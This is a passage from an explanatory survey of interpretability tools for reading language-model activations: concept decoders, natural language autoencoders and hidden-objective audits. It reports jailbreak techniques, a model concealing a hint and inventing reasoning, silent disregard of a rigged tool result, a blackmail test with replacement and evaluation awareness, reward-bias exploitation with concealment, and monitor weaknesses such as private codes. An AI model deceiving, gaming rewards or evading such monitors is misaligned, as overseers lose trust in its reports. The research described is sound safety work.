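This is the same weighted sum that a linear probe computes before the sigmoid. The encoder keeps the 16 highest scores, sets the rest to zero, and builds a new vector from what is left:

h′ = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + s₁₆e₁₆

Each e is a learned vector for one concept. The decoder receives h′ in place of a token's vector, before its first layer.

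In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct includes the information that the user is a woman. The user then asks what might help with brain fog and poor concentration. The encoder receives only the layer-15 activations from the user's message, which doesn't mention gender.

Suppose, with invented scores, that the dictionary had five concepts and the encoder kept two. For one token, "gender" scores 2.1, "female words" 1.7, "health" 0.9, "food" 0.2 and "law" −0.4. The encoder keeps the first two, and the decoder receives

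h′ = 2.1 × e(gender) + 1.7 × e(female words)

The question is whether the assistant assumes a particular gender for the user, and the correct option is "female". In the real example, the list of concepts included one for the word "gender" and one for words such as "her", "girl" and "she". An engineer who doubted the answer could find these concepts there.

### Training the two parts

Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text, which they cut into passages of three 16-token segments. Llama processed the first two segments, the encoder turned the activations from the middle one into concepts, and the decoder used those concepts to predict the last segment token by token. This method needs no labels, and it trains the encoder to produce concepts that help the decoder predict.

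The correct continuation is the web page's own text, which may differ from what Llama would have written, so this stage teaches the PCD about Llama's behaviour only indirectly. Training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions instead gave slightly worse results.

In a training run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing among the top 16 for any token. The researchers added a term to the loss that pushes unused concepts towards activations they already nearly match, which kept over 90% of the concepts in use.

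The researchers then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about its users, such as whether they are married or employed. The questions come from SynthSys, a dataset that includes only conversations in which Llama's replies to several questions all fitted the same assumption. This check ties the labels to the model's behaviour more closely than in LatentQA, where the answers describe only the system prompt. The researchers trained the decoder on 78 attributes and held out gender and age for testing.

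### How a concept gets its label

After training, each concept is a direction with no description. Huang and colleagues described all 32,768 using an automated method from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which was developed for single neurons. The method collects the passages on which a concept is most active and has a language model describe what they share. A second model is then given only the description and predicts how active the concept will be on each token of new passages. The interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, averaged over 400 random concepts.

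Choi and colleagues report that their neuron descriptions match a human expert's on automated measures, but a label can score well and still mislead. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, yet predictions based on it can still correlate highly with the feature's activity. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argue that explaining only a neuron's strongest activations is not enough. PCD labels have the same weakness, because a concept can reach the decoder at a much lower strength than it had in the passages used to label it.

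Another of Huang and colleagues' examples shows that a concept's label can differ greatly from how the decoder uses the concept. The system prompt implies that the user is male, and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. The two relevant concepts have labels for the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appears in the conversation. The decoder has probably learned to treat these concepts as signs that the user is male, but the labels don't show this because they describe only the texts that activate a concept. An engineer who saw these labels without knowing the answer might well have dismissed them as noise.

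### Jailbreaks, hidden hints and implanted concepts

Huang and colleagues tested the PCD on three kinds of unusual behaviour. They compared it with a LatentQA reader trained on the same data and with asking Llama directly. They also ran the PCD without the bottleneck, so the decoder received the full activations.

#### Jailbreaks

The first test combined 50 harmful requests with three known jailbreak techniques. One presents the request as part of a dream, one hides it among harmless tasks, and one breaks it up in a storytelling game. The PCD received the model's activations on the prompt and a question such as "What is the assistant thinking about right now?". Its answer counted as correct if it named the harmful action.

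On the dream prompts, the PCD with 16 concepts succeeded 50% of the time, while LatentQA and direct questioning each succeeded less than 30% of the time. PCDs also did better than both on average across the three techniques. But on the storytelling prompts, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the PCD's score. For each method and technique, the researchers reported the best of three phrasings of the question, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

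The experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the PCD can detect that Llama is about to do something dangerous. The researchers sampled up to ten replies to each prompt until one was harmful, so the same activations could come before either a refusal or a harmful reply. They also left out the prompts that never produced a harmful reply, so they could not check whether the PCD's answers would have been different for those prompts.

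The prompts also contain the harmful request, at least in pieces, so the decoder could have succeeded by text inversion. Some of the direct questions included the same text as a transcript for Llama to comment on, but Llama sometimes refused to discuss it or carried out the jailbreak instead of answering. The PCD's advantage may therefore be that a jailbreak is less likely to keep it from answering.

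#### Secret hints

In the second test, the user asked for a prime number between the 9,950th and the 9,999th, and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". The prompt told Llama to pretend it had worked out the number itself. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation.

The PCD without the bottleneck revealed the hint most often, with LatentQA a close second and direct questioning far behind. With 16 concepts, the PCD revealed the hint at a noticeable rate only after the full 72 million tokens of training.

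The PCD can easily beat direct questioning here because Llama was instructed to conceal the hint. Text inversion could also explain the PCD's answers, which repeat the phrase "top-secret shortcut" from the prompt. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the PCD's answers describe Llama using a shortcut when the prompt contains none.

#### Implanted concepts

Text inversion can't explain success on the third test, because the user's message was always "Hi." The researchers took 58 concepts, such as trees and trumpets, and wrote two similar passages for each, only one of which hinted at the concept. They subtracted the activations of one passage from those of the other, multiplied the difference by three, and added it to the activations for "Hi."

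The PCD named the implanted concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama did, although it had not been trained on steered activations. One of its answers was about the structure and function of roots when the concept was trees, and another was "a virtual assistant" when the concept was dogs.

The steering result is the best evidence of the three that a PCD reads activations rather than recovering the prompt. But activation oracles also detected steering and still did poorly on ordinary reasoning, so this success may not extend to concepts the model represents on its own.

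### More data and the cost of the bottleneck

The PCD improved with more pretraining on web text, especially with the bottleneck in place. On questions about a user's gender and age, it did worse than LatentQA after a short pretraining run but caught up at 36 million tokens. On the storytelling jailbreaks, it began to succeed only at around 72 million tokens. The encoder seems to need a lot of data before it learns to fit the useful information into 16 concepts.

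The interpretability score also rose with training data but began to level off beyond 100 million tokens. With fewer than 36 million tokens, PCD concepts scored higher than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same text. With more data, autoencoders that kept 50 concepts per token overtook them. The researchers suspected that the PCD's training objective caused the levelling off. They trained autoencoders to preserve Llama's predictions instead of its activations, and these levelled off too. Letting the PCD keep more concepts did not clearly help.

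Huang and colleagues call the scaling favourable. They ran their experiments on behaviour with PCDs trained on 9 to 72 million tokens, so these experiments do not show whether the answers keep improving after the interpretability score levels off.

The PCD's concepts are harder to understand than the sparse autoencoder's. When the researchers compared each implanted vector with the most similar concepts in both dictionaries, the autoencoder's labels named the implanted concept directly more often. But a PCD with that autoencoder as a fixed encoder did poorly on the questions about users, so the dictionary that people find easier to read was less useful to the decoder.

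Other models also lose accuracy when they have to work through concepts. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) made a Qwen model predict words through learned concepts. The adapted model did worse overall than the same model without them, mainly because it often got the grammar right but chose the wrong word.

Training with a bottleneck can still help a reader that later works without one. With its bottleneck removed, a PCD has the same architecture as the LatentQA reader and was trained on the same data, but it did substantially better on jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck had forced the decoder to attend to more specific concepts. However, an engineer who removes the bottleneck to improve accuracy also loses the list of concepts she could have checked.

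### Checking an answer against its concepts

The researchers used the list to study 50 harmful requests that Llama refused, usually citing the user's safety. They asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of its answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned "legal or formal contexts".

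Huang and colleagues treat this agreement as independent evidence that legal concerns are present in Llama's activations, because a separate process produced the labels. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The concept was active in almost every case, but the decoder mentioned liability in only half of them. The concept's label also covers "tokens like '.'", and full stops occur in most texts, so the concept may also be active on harmless prompts, for which the researchers give no figure. Requests for help with crimes could also activate legal concepts even if the model refuses for another reason.

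Researchers could delete the legal concept from the list and ask the decoder again. If it still mentioned liability, its answer did not depend on that concept. To test whether Llama's refusal depended on the concept, they could remove the concept's direction from Llama's activations and see whether Llama still refused. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders partly because researchers can remove their features one at a time for such tests. Huang and colleagues ran neither experiment and acknowledge that it is hard to test directly why a model refused.

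The evidence is stronger in a case about arithmetic, where Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error. Dates therefore do seem to contribute to the mistake, although the evidence for this comes from the work on neurons and not from the decoder.

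The list can also carry more information than its length suggests. There are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose 16 concepts out of 32,768, while Llama's vocabulary has only about 2¹⁷ tokens. So the encoder could in principle identify the exact word at each position, and the decoder could then answer from the recovered text. The list also includes each concept's strength, which the labels don't explain. A similar problem in concept bottleneck models is called information leakage, and MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes researchers still looking for ways to stop it.

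Even if the list is complete, the decoder may not have used it. Like other readers that began as copies of the target model, it may answer from its own knowledge instead.

### Compared with a bank of probes

Since each concept's score is a weighted sum, the encoder amounts to 32,768 linear probes on the same activation, but no one had to decide in advance what they should detect. An engineer studying refusals would probably have trained probes for danger and harm, and might never have thought to train one for legal liability.

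If the engineer already has a property in mind, a labelled probe is more dependable. It returns a score for every activation, whereas a concept appears in the list only if it ranks among the top 16. "Russian" could be missing because the model doesn't represent it or because 16 other concepts scored higher. She would also have a lot to read, since a 100-token prompt produces 1,600 entries.

The list, like a set of separate probes, leaves out how its concepts are related. The decoder receives a list for each token in order, so it may be able to infer some relations. But these would appear only in its answer, and the engineer could not check them against the concepts. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt values sparse features because people can inspect them. The logical formulas he proposes would let people inspect relations too.

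## Natural Language Autoencoders: descriptions without a question

An engineer who uses an activation oracle or a Predictive Concept Decoder has to know what to ask. If she has no idea why a model answered an English prompt in Russian, she is unlikely to ask whether the model represents the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore built a reader that needs no question. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), published in May 2026, takes an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. A second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and the reconstruction error is the training signal for both models.

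### From activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it from the compressed version. A sparse autoencoder compresses its input into a list of dictionary items, while an NLA compresses it into English text.

The model that writes the description, called the verbalizer, has the same architecture as the target model. Its prompt is a fixed instruction to describe a vector, with a placeholder for it. The researchers scale the activation to a fixed length and put it in place of the placeholder's token vector. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text. It never receives the target model's prompt or reply.

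The other model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target model without the layers above the one that the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of the original activation h. Training minimises

loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because gradients cannot pass through randomly sampled words. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes those with a smaller reconstruction error more probable.

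Two plain copies of the target model could not learn this reliably, because the untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both copies a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the target model's activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

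The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.9), the squared errors are 0.20 and 0.10, which average 0.15. The FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.70. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

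The warm start usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took several times as much training as the one before.

### A good score without a true description

The verbalizer's reward depends only on the distance between h and ĥ. If the reconstructor turns two descriptions into the same vector, both receive the same reward, even if one is true and the other false.

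Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, illustrate this with a two-part description: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words in the first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the claim about the model's decision, or replacing it with a false one, would not make the reconstruction worse. The description would still identify the activation without explaining what it does.

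The objective doesn't require readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this by using the warm start and penalizing the verbalizer for moving too far from the style it learned there. A verbalizer could also score well by copying the input. Descriptions are limited to about 500 tokens, which is too short to copy a whole training text, but they sometimes quote whole sentences.

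Truth does have some indirect influence. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, the error grew more for true claims than for false ones. But deleting a false claim on a related subject also raised the error more than deleting a false claim on an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this order if reconstruction depended on how close a claim was to the topic, because true claims are usually the closest.

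Descriptions can become less useful while the reconstruction score improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs throughout 500 steps of training on Qwen3-8B. Every test score improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model might be using on a mathematics problem. They suggest that the verbalizer replaced this information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

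### From the Russian replies to the training data

In one of the conversations where Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, the user's English message mentioned vodka. The word probably did not trigger the Russian reply, because the descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before it, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The descriptions portrayed the user as someone whose first language was Russian.

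The researchers then counted language names in the descriptions for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The name of the reply's language appeared well before the reply began, while the names of other foreign languages hardly appeared.

The idea persisted with little in the prompt to support it, which suggested a fault in training. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, the model would have learned to infer a user's native language from faint signs and answer in it. The researchers later found training examples of this kind.

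This is the best example so far of a reader leading to an explanation. No one had to think of the user's native language in advance, and the hypothesis accounts for the Spanish and Arabic replies as well as the Russian ones. However, the descriptions didn't mention faulty data. The researchers made that connection themselves, and retraining the model without the faulty examples would directly test whether those examples caused the switch. The count of language names is also weaker evidence than the descriptions themselves, because it would be the same if the activations represented only that Russian text was coming, and not a belief about the user.

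In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on its own answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, confirmed this. Words about deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

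### Why a question can spoil the answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust an unprompted mention of Russian more than an oracle's answer to a question about Russian, because an oracle can use the question to produce a plausible answer. The verbalizer gets no question, so if "Russian" appears in its description, the word is more likely to have come from the activation.

They saw the problem when they fine-tuned their own verbalizers to answer questions. Simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the test scores by about 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one of these verbalizers gave a made-up answer about users choosing a memorable brand name.

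Leaving out the question removes only one source of bias. The verbalizer learned from summaries in which Claude imagined another model's thoughts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this adds biases they did not study carefully. The person reading the descriptions can also introduce the kind of bias a question would. A conversation of 1,000 tokens yields at least 4,000 snippets, and an engineer who already suspects something will probably find a few that seem to confirm it. This is one reason the researchers advise treating the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and testing those by other means.

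### Steering with an edited description

The reconstructor makes one such test possible because it can turn an edited description into a steering vector. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model had written anything, the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme.

They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the first result from the second to get Δ, and added it to the activation at the end of the line:

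h′ = h + α|h| · Δ/|Δ|

With α at 0.5 or more, the model no longer rhymed with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

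The experiment tests the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. A vector that points from "rabbit" to "mouse" might change the rhyme even if the verbalizer had only guessed "rabbit" from the line about a carrot. The edited text also contained the word the researchers wanted the model to write.

To avoid this second problem, they ran another test with an edit that did not mention the desired output. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers far more often than when they steered with a random vector.

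Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief about what earns a reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, that the added vector may work like a new line in the prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The activation would then influence the choice, but it would be unclear whether it holds a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain numbers. The behaviour is also fragile, since it depended on the size of the reward in the formula and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

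### Evaluation awareness

Before releasing a model, developers observe it in staged situations. The results are less informative if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Some models write that they suspect a test, but a model might also recognise one without mentioning it.

In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, it did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion that the scenario was staged. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

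To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model check the 50 descriptions for references to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if even one description contained such a reference. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. It voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

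Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives some of the individual rates, which were 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% on real conversations. The measure also flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, so the 5% threshold is only just above it.

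#### Three checks without a known answer

Nobody can look up whether a model believed that it was in a test. The researchers therefore changed conditions that ought to make such a belief more or less likely, and checked whether the measure followed:

- They compared evaluations with real use, and the measure was generally higher on evaluations.
- They steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations tried, adding this vector raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.
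- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the measure follows some difference between tests and real use, but not that this difference is a belief. Artificial wording or benchmark layout would change in the same way under all three checks. Some descriptions counted as aware support their doubt. One described the text only as "consistent with swebench task format", and another identified the style of an exam question. The probes in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* had the same weakness. The verbalizer, itself a version of Opus 4.6, may also use its own knowledge of the benchmarks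 to name one from a partly recovered question.

#### What a rate of 20% means

The rates don't measure how strongly or how often a model suspects a test. If each description independently had a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test, 22% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 descriptions per transcript. With 100, 39% would, even though the model was the same.

The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate of stated suspicion because the model stated its suspicion in only a small part of a long response, and the 50 random tokens often fell elsewhere. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions.

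They considered asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. But the model could draw a conclusion it hadn't drawn while responding, or lie. They acknowledge that linear probes may avoid both problems as well, but they did not compare any with the NLA. The verbalizer's advantage is that it can name the benchmark or the reason for the model's suspicion, which would help an engineer make the test more convincing.

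### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the input. For the couplet about the carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore give more weight to repeated themes than to single details. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction score improved.

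These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the transcript. Claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked this way, because no one has a transcript of it. Repeated claims about the reasoning could also be wrong, if the verbalizer draws the same wrong conclusion from similar activations.

#### How much the details matter to the score

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) audits the specific claims in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. It changes one claim at a time to a false alternative and measures how much the reconstruction worsens. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the 1,517 claims noticeably affected the score when changed.

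The true share is probably higher, because the test is insensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. But linear probes recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general topic, so the activations may lack many of the details. Claude had the full text when it wrote the warm-start summaries, so the verbalizer may have learned to write more precisely than a single activation can support.

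Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on one released NLA. A description won if the reconstructor's output for it was closest to the real activation. The correct description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2% of 35 comparisons with copies of itself in which one claim had been made false. The second result is about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, so it could be luck.

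The comparison assumes that the verbalizer's original description was true. If the original detail was invented, replacing it with another invented detail should make little difference, which may partly explain the near-chance result. Either way, an engineer can't use the reconstruction score to tell which details to believe.

#### Rewarding accuracy directly

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward for accuracy. For the last 50 training steps, a language model judge compared the descriptions with the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, and only the ability to detect injected concepts declined. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and tentative. The judge can check only claims about the text, so it is unclear whether claims about the model's reasoning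 also improved.

### Private codes between the two models

Since the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a code that people can't read, for example by storing information in the order of the snippets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï had a separate model reword descriptions and also found a small loss, 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description.

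Rewording the description would not expose every code. If the two models had come to use "Thursday" for texts about cats, a paraphrase or a French translation would still mention Thursday, and the reconstructor would produce the right activation.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small NLAs trained on artificial stories and marketplace listings, where the full content of every text was known. All five standard training runs produced false claims that the reconstruction depended on. To confirm that the wording was a private code, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on this verbalizer's output. The share of false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

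These toy models filled slots in fixed templates, so they could develop arbitrary codes much more easily than a large model that training keeps close to ordinary English. The same swap would still be a useful check on the Claude NLAs, because the rewording tests can't rule out a shared false vocabulary.

Dingeto also used probes to check a reader's claims. He first gave the target model, the small Pythia-160M, extra training that made chosen words in its input easy for a linear probe to detect. A separate probe then scored the verbalizer's true claims about those words above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. When Dingeto edited descriptions to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still reached 0.95. This check covers only content chosen in advance, and developers would have to change how they train the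 target model.

### Information that may not fit into words

An NLA has to put what it finds into words, while a probe needs only a direction that separates the examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information in activations may not be expressible in language. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods can detect it. They did not encounter this problem in their audits, but it would be easy to overlook, because a description that left out the information would read just as fluently.

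A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), makes the worry more concrete. It studies the representations that a model can put into words, which it calls the J-space. According to Anthropic, Claude can use these representations flexibly. For example, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. But most of what the model does, including writing fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space, and Claude still conversed normally when the researchers blocked it.

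That finding concerns what a model can report about itself, but a verbalizer gets extra training and may learn to describe more. The J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations. An NLA's squared error gives most weight to large components, so training may favour descriptions of the rest of the activation over descriptions of these patterns, even though they are the easiest part to put into words.

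An NLA also reads only one layer. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of earlier layers revealed some secret words in the Taboo game more reliably than descriptions of the layer used in training. When they gave the verbalizer 28 layers at once, it recovered more of these words.

### The cost of describing every token

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical at roughly that scale. Even the evaluation awareness measure, which uses 50 activations per transcript, requires about 25,000 tokens. An engineer using an NLA therefore has to choose which tokens to describe, whereas a linear probe can monitor all of them.

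Training also takes a lot of compute. Raising the FVE of an NLA for Google's Gemma 3 27B from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to save computation by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. Whether this works depends on how far the information is spread. In Taboo, references to the secret word are concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging over more tokens diluted them. In another test, Qwen made up the result of a broken tool, and averaging over more tokens revealed this more often, until the window extended beyond the made-up passage. The best width varies with the information, so an engineer who doesn't know what she is looking for can't know which width to use.

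### Descriptions compared with the transcript

An engineer usually has the transcript, so a description is useful only if it contains information she could not easily get from the text. Bazzani and Mossing found one case where descriptions were useful in this way. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, giving it either the text itself or NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking the question.

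The activations therefore contained information that Qwen did not use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an engineer with access to a stronger model would gain little from the activations. They would help more when the target is the strongest model available.

A harder test is whether descriptions help to predict what a model will do when someone edits the prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), a group that includes three of the NLA's developers, built an automated system to find odd model behaviour and investigate its causes. In one example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30 responses, so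 the original names had apparently misled it.

The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would substantially change the behaviour. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcript and asked it to predict the outcome, with or without one of three tools: an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions for either Gemma or Qwen3-8B. Other predictor models, different settings and an overnight search for better prompts made no difference.

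Opus did use the tools' output, which sometimes helped and sometimes misled it. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour in question. But when the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. An engineer using an NLA may therefore have to work out for herself whether the two are connected.

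All three tools had previously helped to audit models deliberately fine-tuned to hide a trait. The result also suggests that readers' success in such tests may not carry over to behaviours that arise in ordinary use, as these did.

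## Finding the hidden objective of a deliberately misaligned model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., Anthropic, 2025) introduced a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to hide a trait. Auditors have examined this model several times, using different tools. The model does odd things, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and an audit succeeds only if the auditor finds out why.

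### Fifty-two invented biases

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on people's judgements of which responses are better, then use its scores in reinforcement learning, which requires more ratings than people could provide. The language model learns to produce whatever scores highly, even when the reward model is mistaken. If the reward model overrates flattery, for example, the language model learns to flatter.

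Marks and colleagues invented a set of such mistakes. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the target model first trained on documents about a made-up paper, supposedly by a research group at Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models are said to share. Some are harmless, like a preference for chocolate, but others could hurt people, like a dislike of responses that recommend seeing a doctor. In a second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences in its replies and to conceal this.

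The researchers left the other five biases out of training to test whether the model had learned a general objective or only 47 habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show that training can produce either result in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B with two kinds of second-stage training. One version learned from pairs of replies in which one reply exploited more of the biases than the other, and it then exploited the held-out biases more often too. The other version only imitated the replies that exploited the most biases. It exploited the biases in its training more often than before, but the held-out ones less often. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues suspect that imperfect filtering of the data caused part of this difference. Still, an auditor who saw both versions put chocolate in a salad dressing could not have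 used that quirk to tell them apart.

### A quirk and its cause

"The model adds chocolate to recipes" correctly describes a quirk but predicts only more chocolate. The broader description, "the model does what it believes reward models prefer", predicts the needless decimal places, the film recommendations and the missing advice to see a doctor as well as the chocolate. It also predicts what the model will do when it learns of a new preference.

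Sheshadri and colleagues tested this last prediction. They gave the model news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. If the model's objective is specific to reward models, it should adopt the preference more often when the article attributes it to them than when it attributes it to another group, such as mathematicians. This difference grew by 11 percentage points during training for the Haiku model but hardly grew for the Llama version, so the rebuilt model's objective may be narrower.

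The objective also explains the concealment, because one of the invented preferences is that reward models give low scores to responses admitting that flaws in training may have shaped a model's behaviour. A user asked the rebuilt model why it had given a figure both as a percentage and as odds. Before the training in concealment, the model attributed this to biases in reward models and mentioned the Oxford study. Afterwards, it said it simply found the format helpful.

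### Audits with access to the training data

Marks and colleagues gave the Haiku model to four human teams that did not know its objective. Three teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find it.

Prompting did sometimes work, however. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the original researchers also had the model continue texts that discussed the assistant in the third person, and 11.4% of the samples revealed information about reward model biases. The model had learned not to reveal its objective when acting as the assistant, and this method avoids that role. The same method almost never worked on the Llama version.

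A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore built an agent to do the auditing, which it described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The agent could chat with the target model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. For comparison, at least one of four independent runs would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Anthropic tested the agent on the same game it had used to develop it, so both rates may be lower on other models.

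Data search and interpretability tools were essential to these wins. In one published final report, an Anthropic agent traced the model's behaviour to "coordinated fabricated content" and counted more than 630 references to invented studies. This explains well where the quirks came from, but it depends on documents that describe the quirks and their cause. Ordinary training data may contain nothing so explicit about a model's faults.

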